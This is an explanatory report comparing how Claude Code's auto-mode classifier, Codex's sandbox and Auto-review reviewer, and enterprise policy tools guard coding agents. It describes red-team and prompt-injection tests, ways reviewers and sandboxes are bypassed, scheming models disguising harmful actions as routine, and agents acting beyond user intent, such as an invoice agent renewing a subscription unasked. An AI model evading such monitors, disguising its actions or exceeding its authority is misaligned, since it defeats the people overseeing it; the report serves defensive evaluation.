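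Wu and colleagues built Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox and records its effects. A model then decides whether to keep the result or undo it. They tested Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, keeping the same agent and the same model for making decisions. On SABER, a set of 682 risky coding tasks, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On 102 tasks that hid the harmful behavior inside a tool, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

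Neither the agent nor the deciding model came from Anthropic, so the results don't measure how often auto mode fails for customers. They do show that better information can matter more than a stricter classifier. Caper can't retrieve data that has left the computer, so the trial run has to take place without open network access. A malicious program might also detect the trial and wait until it ends to act.

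### The classifier against human reviewers

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is a study of 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing dangerous.

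The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic published the 800 and the 6, and the other two counts are calculated from the totals. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so an inattentive person reviewing commands after the classifier would have added very little. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

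The test environment probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. A developer connected to a live database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. It has more trouble deciding whether a vague request authorizes a risky action. The study doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. However, the 0.4% false alarm rate in the launch tests suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything.

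Even so, the gap is too large for these limits to explain entirely. It is strong evidence that auto mode beats a person who approves prompts out of habit, but not that it beats someone who reads each command. Anthropic said at launch that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

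This evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have had a higher overall rate of serious harm, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or the flagging rates, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

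### Apollo Research's attacks

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out which the classifier would miss. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic then gave the classifier clearer rules about where data could go and more information, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work.

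Apollo tested the new version of auto mode on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the separate set is better evidence that the changes will work against new attacks.

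The figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but confirms that Anthropic adopted its recommendations. It also identifies problems that more information won't fully solve. A classifier that steps in when the agent writes a risky change interrupts harmless work, but one that waits until the change takes effect has fewer chances to stop the harm. Giving the classifier more context helps it decide but exposes it to more injected text.

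Apollo plans to repeat such tests when a new classifier comes out or when models become riskier. That makes sense because Anthropic can change the classifier without releasing a new model, and a system card describes only the version that was tested.

Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. Those results include a test by Trajectory Labs in which no attack on Anthropic's newer models succeeded in auto mode. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals data. Willison doesn't see how any version of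 auto mode could stop that. A sandbox with strict network limits could stop it if the program had to send the data to an unapproved address.

In addition to the classifier, Anthropic limits what agents can reach. It says in a post on containment that it has put most of its engineering effort into these limits. The sandbox and auto mode work independently, so a customer can use both.

### What administrators can fix

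A firm's administrators can impose central settings that generally override each developer's own. They can turn auto mode off, make Manual the default, or forbid the mode that bypasses permission checks. They can also write deny rules, which block an action before it reaches the classifier. Anthropic recommends central deny rules for anything that must never happen, because neither developers nor the classifier can override them.

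Administrators can adjust the classifier by describing in ordinary English which repositories, storage and web domains belong to the firm. Until they do, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it. Administrators can also add their own hard and soft denials, but a developer can add an exception that overrides a soft one. An administrator can easily delete the built-in rule against data leaks by accident, by writing a new list of hard denials without the marker that keeps the defaults.

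Deny rules depend on how the agent writes a command. A rule against `curl`, a common program for transferring data, won't match if the agent uses the program's full file path. To block the connection itself, the firm needs the sandbox's network limits. In October, Anthropic (2026) added a central setting that stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the project folder in any mode. The setting doesn't cover shell commands, so the firm again needs a sandbox to restrict those.

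When a firm delivers central settings through Anthropic's servers, a session on a new machine can also start before they load, and can continue without them if the download fails. Administrators can prevent this by requiring Claude Code to load the settings before it starts, or by installing them directly on each computer. Settings from the server currently apply to everyone in the organisation, so a firm can't use them to give its database team stricter rules than its web designers (Anthropic).

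### What users still have to review

Anthropic's security guide says users are responsible for reviewing code and commands "for safety before approval" (Anthropic). That makes sense in Manual mode, where a person approves each command. In auto mode, most commands run without anyone's approval, so the sentence doesn't settle who is responsible when the classifier lets through something it should have blocked.

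Anthropic still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Its documentation extends this advice to "sensitive operations" in general.

By default, the classifier blocks Claude from releasing code to live systems, migrating databases, destroying cloud infrastructure and merging code that no person has approved. But a user can lift a block by specifically requesting the action. A developer who asks Claude to run a particular migration may therefore not see the exact command before it runs.

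A firm that wants a person to read that command has to add an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. Like a deny rule, an ask rule for `git push`, which uploads code, misses some other ways of writing the command. For firms that need a more reliable check, Anthropic suggests a hook, a small program that inspects the whole command before it runs. The firm has to write the hook itself and decide which changes are important enough to trigger it.

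## Codex: a sandbox first, then a reviewer at its edge

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does much the same job as Claude Code, and like Anthropic, OpenAI supplies both the model and the harness. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks most risky commands, and a customer can add a sandbox. Codex instead runs local commands in a sandbox by default, and a check takes place only when the agent asks to go beyond it.

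*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes user-controlled limits on file and network access. Bolin, who works on Codex, calls training and alignment the foundation of OpenAI's approach and says the harness adds further protections.

### Two separate settings

Codex's sandbox mode limits which files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the network. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common choices for each setting.

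| Setting | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands |
| Sandbox mode | `workspace-write` | Codex can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there |
| Sandbox mode | `danger-full-access` | No limits on files or network |
| Approval policy | `untrusted` | Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set |
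| Approval policy | `on-request` | Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| Approval policy | `never` | Codex never asks |

The workspace is the folder where the developer started Codex, plus the computer's temporary folders.

Because the settings are separate, an agent that never asks for permission can still be tightly restricted. For example, a firm might use `read-only` and `never` to have Codex inspect its code unattended every night. Codex could read the code and report problems without waiting for approval, but it couldn't change anything. Only `danger-full-access` combined with `never` removes both protections. The shortcut for that combination is `--yolo`, and OpenAI recommends against it.

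According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default recommends `workspace-write` and `on-request` for folders under version control, where developers can undo changes, and `read-only` for other folders. Commands have no network access in either case. Codex can search the web, but by default it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces its exposure to injected instructions on live pages.

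A few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. This limits the damage from a command like `make clean`, which Codex can run in the workspace without asking. Even if the command deleted all the source code, the history would remain, so the developer would lose only the work since the last recorded version.

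The default sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. A command could therefore open a file of access keys outside the project, and only the network block would stop it from sending them to a stranger. A user who turns on network access weakens the protection of every file Codex can read. Codex has a setting that makes chosen files unreadable, but someone has to configure it.

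Tools that connect Codex to outside services follow different rules. Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool labelled destructive, but the tool's maker supplies the label. If the maker leaves it out, Codex might not ask for approval unless the customer has set that tool to require it. So a company that neither trained the model nor built the harness can affect whether a person sees a dangerous action before it happens.

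Customers can also run Codex in OpenAI's cloud, where OpenAI supplies the environment as well as the model and the harness. Each task gets an isolated container and runs in two phases. The setup phase can use the network to install software and has access to any passwords or keys the customer has stored for the task. Codex removes these before the agent starts work, so the agent cannot reveal them even if it obeys an injected instruction. The agent then works offline unless the customer has allowed internet access.

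### Getting the operating system to enforce the limits

The sandbox also covers any program that Codex starts. If Codex runs a project's tests, and the tests start a second program, the same limits apply to both. The operating system has to enforce these limits. macOS and Linux already had suitable tools, but Windows didn't. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

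OpenAI's first Windows prototype limited file changes effectively, but its network block was weak. The prototype changed the settings that programs usually check before connecting to the internet, sending their traffic to an address where nothing answered. This stopped many ordinary developer tools, but a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. Wiesen notes that plenty of harmless software would do so too, and OpenAI judged this too risky.

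In the current version, Codex runs commands under a separate Windows user account, and Windows Firewall blocks that account's outgoing connections. A program can't opt out of this block. But the setup requires an administrator's approval, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

Sandboxes can still have flaws. In August 2026, a researcher told OpenAI about two flaws that let code escape without an approval prompt, and OpenAI fixed both within eight days, according to *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent* (Smith, 2026).

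Sometimes the customer has to provide the isolation. A container, such as one made with Docker, can block functions that Codex's Linux sandbox needs to work. In that case, OpenAI advises customers to secure the container and run Codex inside it with full access. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's login details, so OpenAI recommends doing this only with trusted code.

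### A request to leave the sandbox

Codex users grew tired of approval prompts, just as Claude Code users did. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which would let Codex start another copy of itself without a sandbox.

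In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person. The main agent keeps the same sandbox and limits.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a failing test, and the fix requires a software package from the internet. The sandbox blocks the download, so Codex asks to run the command outside the sandbox. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates the main agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

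The reviewer bases its decision on what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need clear enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical-risk actions. It would probably allow the download of a well-known package for a test, but it should block an upload of the project's access keys to an unknown site. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

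After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It has to find a materially safer way or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. At a similar point, Claude Code instead goes back to asking the user for permission.

A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can pick the action from a list and approve it. The approval permits one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

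OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the main agent has a conflict of interest. Training rewards the main agent for completing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge each proposed action, and OpenAI can test and improve the reviewer separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much such a reviewer should see. Codex's reviewer gets tool results and the agent's visible updates, most of which Claude Code withholds from its classifier. In the example, Codex's reviewer can check whether the package name came from the project's own files or from a web page. But it may also read any text on that page meant to mislead an AI reviewer.

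The companies also chose different defaults. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans. In the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the menu. OpenAI therefore leaves more of these decisions with the customer by default.

### Ten thousand actions

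Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Codex asked to take the other 720 outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

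So the user was interrupted three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI puts the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold. The sandbox already permitted most of the work without review, and the reviewer made nearly all of the remaining decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that these proportions would change in a firm with a tighter sandbox or a different kind of work.

The snapshot doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right. To measure how often Auto-review gets in the way, OpenAI ran it on requests that its staff had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. This is good evidence that Auto-review rarely blocks ordinary work, but weaker evidence of good judgement. A reviewer that copied the staff's mistakes would also score well, and OpenAI built Auto-review partly on the grounds that people approve commands they don't fully understand.

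### How many dangerous actions it stops

OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases because dangerous requests are rare in its own staff's work. In the first set, an overeager agent tried to do something harmful that the user hadn't intended, such as transferring data, weakening security settings or carrying out an irreversible operation. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these actions.

In the second set, injected instructions caused the dangerous requests. Auto-review denied 99.3% of those that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data to an outside site. Across all categories, which also include destructive deletions and tampering with data, it denied 90.2%, according to a footnote.

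OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it didn't consider them serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. If they were right, some of those cases shouldn't have counted as failures, and the true figure is above 90.2%. But the 99.3% figure excludes attacks that delete data, so a firm that worries mainly about losing data shouldn't rely on it.

How many dangerous requests a reviewer with a 90% detection rate misses depends on how often such requests occur. If all seven denials in the snapshot were correct, and Auto-review also catches 90.3% of dangerous requests in real work, it would have missed fewer than one dangerous request in the 10,000 actions. At that rate, a large firm whose agents took a million actions would have about 75 misses. Both assumptions are optimistic, since Auto-review may make more errors in unfamiliar settings, but the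 calculation shows why a tool can seem safe to each developer while regularly failing somewhere in the company.

These rates apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. The reviewer doesn't check harmful edits inside the workspace, or commands that destroy the developer's unsaved work there. Claude Code has a similar gap because its classifier skips most edits inside the project, though it reviews many commands that Codex would run in the sandbox without review.

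OpenAI says that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". People and automated tools attacking the system misled it into approving commands in some cases. OpenAI is fixing these cases but doesn't expect this kind of reviewer to ever give deterministic guarantees.

Auto-review is also not meant to protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could describe a harmful action so that it looks routine, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that this risk needs other methods, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. The main agent's honesty therefore still matters, even though a different agent makes the decision.

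The reviewer's quality also depends on the model behind it. In April, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning as the reviewer, and found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and understanding what the user wanted. Better training can therefore improve a check outside the main model, if the harness provider is willing to pay for a stronger reviewer and wait for its answers.

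### How OpenAI restricts its own staff

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the Codex configuration it uses internally. This configuration is much stricter than the defaults in some respects and looser in others.

The central settings let staff choose only `read-only` or `workspace-write`, not full access, and staff can't override them. Auto-review handles requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI also adds developers' usual project folders to the area where Codex can write, so routine work across several projects doesn't trigger a review.

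OpenAI sorts the sites Codex might connect to into three categories. Codex can connect to expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own sites and Microsoft's login service, without asking. It can't connect to blocked sites such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text publicly. It needs approval for unfamiliar sites. A person chose each entry on the allowed and blocked lists, and the blocks don't depend on any model detecting a leak.

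Command rules similarly let Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub or inspect the state of running systems outside the sandbox without approval, because these commands only read information. Other rules can block dangerous commands or force a review. OpenAI advises customers to keep rules narrow, because a broad one can remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard. If the reviewer receives too many trivial requests, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox before loosening the reviewer's policy.

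OpenAI also keeps logs of Codex's use, including users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When security software reports something unusual on an employee's computer, a separate AI agent reads the logs to work out what the user asked for and what Codex did. It passes its analysis to the security team, which distinguishes harmless mistakes from incidents that need action. For agents that run persistently, OpenAI combines the sandbox and Auto-review with separate agent identities and further monitoring.

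By late April, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed at OpenAI. This suggests that engineers can tolerate the restrictions in daily work, at least at a company where they know the product unusually well. OpenAI hasn't published incident counts from before and after the change, so its internal use doesn't show how much harm the set-up prevents.

Customers have to set up this arrangement themselves after installing Codex. Full access remains available unless an administrator forbids it, and Codex doesn't export its logs until someone turns that on. An administrator can also replace the part of the reviewer's policy that describes the firm, and the replacement overrides anything a developer writes. OpenAI supplies the controls, but each customer has to decide which sites its agents may reach and which commands they may run. OpenAI was in a good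 position to do this for itself because it was the model developer, the harness provider and the deploying firm.

### The same attacks on Codex and Claude Code

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack succeeded if it led the agent to do something that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published the following attack success rates.

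| Model and harness | Checks bypassed | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (Full Access) | 5.83% (Auto-review) |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results correspond to 137 successful attacks with Full Access and 42 with Auto-review, so the software around the model prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The sandbox may account for some of this reduction, because switching from Full Access to Auto-review also turns it on.

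Even with checks bypassed, the Claude models resisted nearly every attack. If the average covers the three models that Trajectory Labs tested in auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), only two of 2,160 such attempts succeeded. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, so its perfect score is weak evidence about the classifier, though good evidence about the product as a whole.

In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the outside checks. GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review still did much worse than Claude models with their permission checks bypassed. A harness provider can greatly reduce the consequences of a model's weakness, but here the harness couldn't fully make up for that weakness. The test can't completely separate the effects of the model and the harness, because nobody ran Claude in Codex or GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code, and the two harnesses may give their models different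 instructions even with the checks bypassed.

The test also left out some of each product's defenses. Both agents used a simple browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools returned text. In OpenAI's own browser feature, Auto-review checks each visit to a new site. With an outside tool, it checks only calls that need approval. Anthropic doesn't report how Trajectory Labs set this up, so some of the 42 successful attacks may never have reached Auto-review. Anthropic recommends treating the results as a measurement of the underlying models.

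Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, since it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. Trajectory Labs withheld the 72 scenarios from Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as tuning to the test. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which might have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage if they shared its weaknesses. But Anthropic had also had time to find those weaknesses and train them out, so it isn't clear which company the choice favoured.

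Attackers who tuned their methods to the newer models would probably do better against all of them. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says worked 80% of the time.

The result for Codex is also out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the comparison. Anthropic notes that the update could change the results.

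## What deploying firms are asked to secure, and how they do it

Unlike OpenAI with Codex, most firms that deploy agents buy the model, the harness or both from another company. In 2026, three industry publications set out which protections the buyer should provide.

### Three lists of duties

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS, published its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* in May 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its brief in June, and OpenAI published its guide for corporate security chiefs in August.

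All three come largely from companies that sell AI or the equipment and software around it. Contributors to CoSAI's paper include employees of Cisco, Intel and Meta, and its reviewers include employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Dell, though CoSAI notes that the paper doesn't necessarily represent its members' views. Many of these companies also deploy agents, so they have some interest in fair terms for deployers, but as suppliers they save money and trouble whenever a duty falls to their customers.

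The main duties compare as follows.

| | Model developer | Harness or platform provider | Deploying firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Secure training, testing, documentation of weaknesses | Sandboxing, main responsibility for safety controls on tool use | Acceptable risk levels, data classification, named owners for risks, incident plans |
| Frontier Model Forum | Assessing general risks, defending against prompt injection | No specific duties | Sandboxing, minimal access, monitoring, input and output checks, audit logs |
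| OpenAI | Running the model service, processing the data it receives | Service security, separation between customers, protection of stored credentials | Inventory of agents, limits on each task, approvals, monitoring, incident response |

The lists differ on who should handle sandboxing. CoSAI assigns it to companies that provide agent platforms and frameworks, while the Forum assigns it to deploying firms. If a supplier followed the Forum's list and its customer followed CoSAI's, each could assume the other had set up the sandbox.

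The Forum's brief describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement, but its section on roles only defines harness providers and lists no such duties for them. A firm that runs one company's model in another's harness therefore gets little guidance from the brief on what to expect of the harness provider.

CoSAI distinguishes the application developer, which builds the product around the model, from the organisation that uses the product. A firm that builds its own agent has both roles, so it also has to validate inputs, filter outputs and control which users have access.

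CoSAI gives the most specific guidance on stopping an agent. For agents that people supervise only when something unusual happens, it asks firms to test the kill switch every month or after each deployment. Its example timetable allows ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation, and an incident commander must authorize the halt. Few firms could meet that limit without someone on duty whenever the agent was running.

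### How duties move with the harness

OpenAI distinguishes between enterprise-managed and platform-managed agents. A firm runs an enterprise-managed agent on infrastructure it controls, and the supplier provides only the model. With a platform-managed agent, the supplier also operates the platform and the harness.

An employer that runs its expense agent on its own servers has to isolate the agent from other systems, protect the login for the expense software and restrict the agent's network access. If the employer moves the agent to a supplier's platform, the supplier secures the machines and keeps each customer's data separate. The employer still decides who can use the agent, which data it can open and which actions need approval.

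Responsibility for credentials is harder to divide. If the platform stores the login for the expense system, the platform's supplier has to protect it and enforce the access limits. The employer has to make sure that the login can only be used to file claims. The supplier could therefore meet its responsibilities while the agent used an administrator's account that the employer should never have connected.

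According to OpenAI's guide, whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome" under both arrangements. A good argument for this is that the deploying firm chose the task, granted the access, and knows facts about its business that no supplier knows, such as which database is live.

But the firm doesn't control every cause of a bad outcome. If a platform failed to keep its customers apart and one customer's agent read another's receipts, the platform would be at fault, and OpenAI makes the platform operator responsible for that separation. The statement makes more sense as a rule about who has to deal with the consequences. The employer has to inform its staff and correct its accounts, even if the supplier caused the problem. Whether it can recover the cost depends on the law and its contracts.

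OpenAI suggests that firms assess an agent by what it can reach, how much harm remains possible with controls in place, and the most consequential action it can complete before a person or another system has to make a decision. It gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before sending limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read sensitive records, and those records could still leak in other ways.

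The Frontier Model Forum offers a simpler test, known as the "lethal trifecta". An agent becomes much more dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. One proposed remedy is to deny every agent at least one of the three. An agent that pays invoices needs all three, since it reads documents from strangers, has access to the firm's accounts and sends money out. The firm could instead restrict one, for example by letting the agent pay only suppliers that a person has already approved. The Forum acknowledges that such limits make agents less useful.

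### A data leak with four accountable parties

CoSAI works through a case in which an attacker uses prompt injection to bypass a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot then reveals personal data from a connected database.

CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for how susceptible the base model is to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for protections that limit how far damage spreads, such as isolation between customers. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, input checks and data access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and maintaining an incident plan.

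CoSAI wants each party to repair its own controls instead of blaming someone else. Usually, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. CoSAI's approach helps during an incident because the developer can cut off the chatbot's database access immediately, whereas the model provider might need months to train a more resistant model.

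The framework's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. In CoSAI's tables, the accountable party answers for the result, while a "responsible" party may do the work. The rule depends on everyone agreeing what the components are, which can be hard for something like the chatbot's guardrail. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for "content filtering & moderation" and the application developer for "application safety systems". A filter meant to stop the chatbot from revealing personal data could reasonably go under either heading.

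CoSAI's own tables also depart from the rule. In its list of the evidence each party should provide, three of the five layers have two accountable parties. Those parties may answer for different components within a layer. But for highly autonomous agents, CoSAI says the agent platform's provider and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behavior, which comes from the whole system and can't be divided neatly into components.

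Responsibility is harder to assign for OpenAI's invoice agent, which tries to renew the firm's document-signing subscription. Each component does what it was built to do, so asking which layer's controls failed doesn't show who is responsible.

As a fallback, CoSAI makes the organisation accountable for defining the limits of autonomous operation, so the deploying firm would answer for the renewal, as it would under OpenAI's guide. This is defensible, because the firm was best placed to decide that renewals need approval. But when a failure comes from the combination of parts, responsibility tends to fall on the firm even if better training would have led the model to stop and ask.

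CoSAI doesn't say what should happen to a party that fails in its duties. It leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts.

### Giving the agent its own identity

A firm can't enforce separate limits on an agent if its systems can't distinguish the agent from an employee. If the invoice agent uses an employee's login, it can do anything the employee can, and the payment records won't show which of them acted. OpenAI therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of the staff who use it.

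In OpenAI's scheme, the firm's systems create a task token when an employee gives the agent a job. The token can record who asked, which running agent is doing the work and what the agent is allowed to do for that task. The agent's software then exchanges the token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a specific system and action. One might let the agent read purchase orders but not change them. This access ends when the task ends.

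A separate credential manager can keep passwords and keys out of the text the model reads. For the same reason, Codex's cloud version removes them before the agent starts work. The agent can still misuse whatever access a credential gives, so limiting that access matters as much as keeping the credential secret.

Short-lived credentials also help when something goes wrong, but security teams need a way to stop the agent and a separate way to cancel its credentials. Stopping the agent may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and cancelling its credentials doesn't stop work already under way. OpenAI advises firms to have both controls and to keep records that connect the person who started the task with the agent, its actions and their effects.

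Much of this is still recommended rather than settled practice. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity management as an open problem. Common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 assume that software behaves predictably and that a single person or machine is making the request, but an agent may act for one person while using several services and starting other agents. OpenAI's guide cites a proposal for agent authentication that is not yet an internet standard.

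Temporary permissions are also less suited to recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox. The Forum points out that much of an agent's value comes from these tasks. If the agent had to request access each morning, the user would soon either approve the requests without reading them or stop using the agent.

### The rule that stops the renewal

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a system for enforcing such limits on agents built with its AgentCore service. AWS runs the system, and each customer writes its own rules. The system became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

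When an agent calls a tool through an AgentCore gateway, a policy engine similar to Google's checks the request before the tool receives it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the check runs outside the agent's code, so the result doesn't depend on how the customer built the agent.

Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Each rule permits or forbids something, identifies the users, actions and resources it covers, and can add conditions. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds of less than $500. The engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it (AWS).

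Suppose the firm with the invoice agent uses one of AWS's sample rules, which lets users with payment authority transfer less than $10,000. The rule would allow a $600 subscription renewal. It can check who is asking and what the tool request contains, such as the amount, but not why the agent is making the payment.

If the firm made subscription renewals a separate tool, the default denial would block them until someone wrote a rule allowing them. But OpenAI's invoice agent tries to pay for the renewal through the ordinary payment system. To stop it, the engine must be able to check whether anyone approved that particular payment.

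Cedar can't do this alone because it evaluates each request in isolation. This makes its decisions repeatable and easy to audit, but it also means Cedar can't describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). AWS therefore added Dogwood, a compatible language whose rules can depend on what the agent did earlier.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. The firm could adapt this rule to its invoices, so that the engine permits a payment only if the approval tool returned "approved" for the same vendor, invoice number and amount in the same session and within the past hour.

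Approved invoices would then go through as usual. The engine would deny the subscription renewal because it had no matching approval. The agent could ask for approval, which would alert someone to the new commitment before it bound the firm.

This works only if the firm removes the old $10,000 rule. A request needs only one rule that permits it, so the engine would otherwise allow the renewal under the old one. The approval also has to come from a person or a purchasing system that the agent can't influence. If the agent could approve its own payments, the new rule would provide no protection.

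Dogwood can look back at most 24 hours, so an approval given on Friday afternoon can't authorise a payment on Monday morning. The firm would have to renew the approval or keep a record of it in another system.

The calling software supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with no history. This is safe under the approval rule, because the engine finds no approval and denies the payment. But if a rule allows at most five payments per session, starting a new session resets the count, so the firm would need another control to limit the agent's total spending.

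AgentCore checks only requests that pass through its gateway. If the agent also had a web browser and a saved company card, it could renew the subscription on the vendor's website without the engine receiving a request. Temporal rules also don't work across AWS accounts or regions, and any outside component in the chain has to pass along the token that links the agent's actions. A firm with a complicated network could easily believe a rule applied where it didn't.

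AWS gives firms some help with avoiding mistakes in their rules. A firm can describe a rule in plain English, and the system translates it into Cedar and checks whether it is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A test mode logs what the engine would have decided without blocking anything, so the rules won't stop any payments until the firm leaves that mode. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a rule that disables every tool behind the gateway in an emergency.

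### Safety monitoring in the customer's own cloud

Enforcement rules deal with individual actions or short sequences, but misuse can span many sessions and accounts. A thief with a stolen key might make requests that each look ordinary. To detect such patterns, a developer has to keep data long enough to compare requests, and many corporate customers don't want it to.

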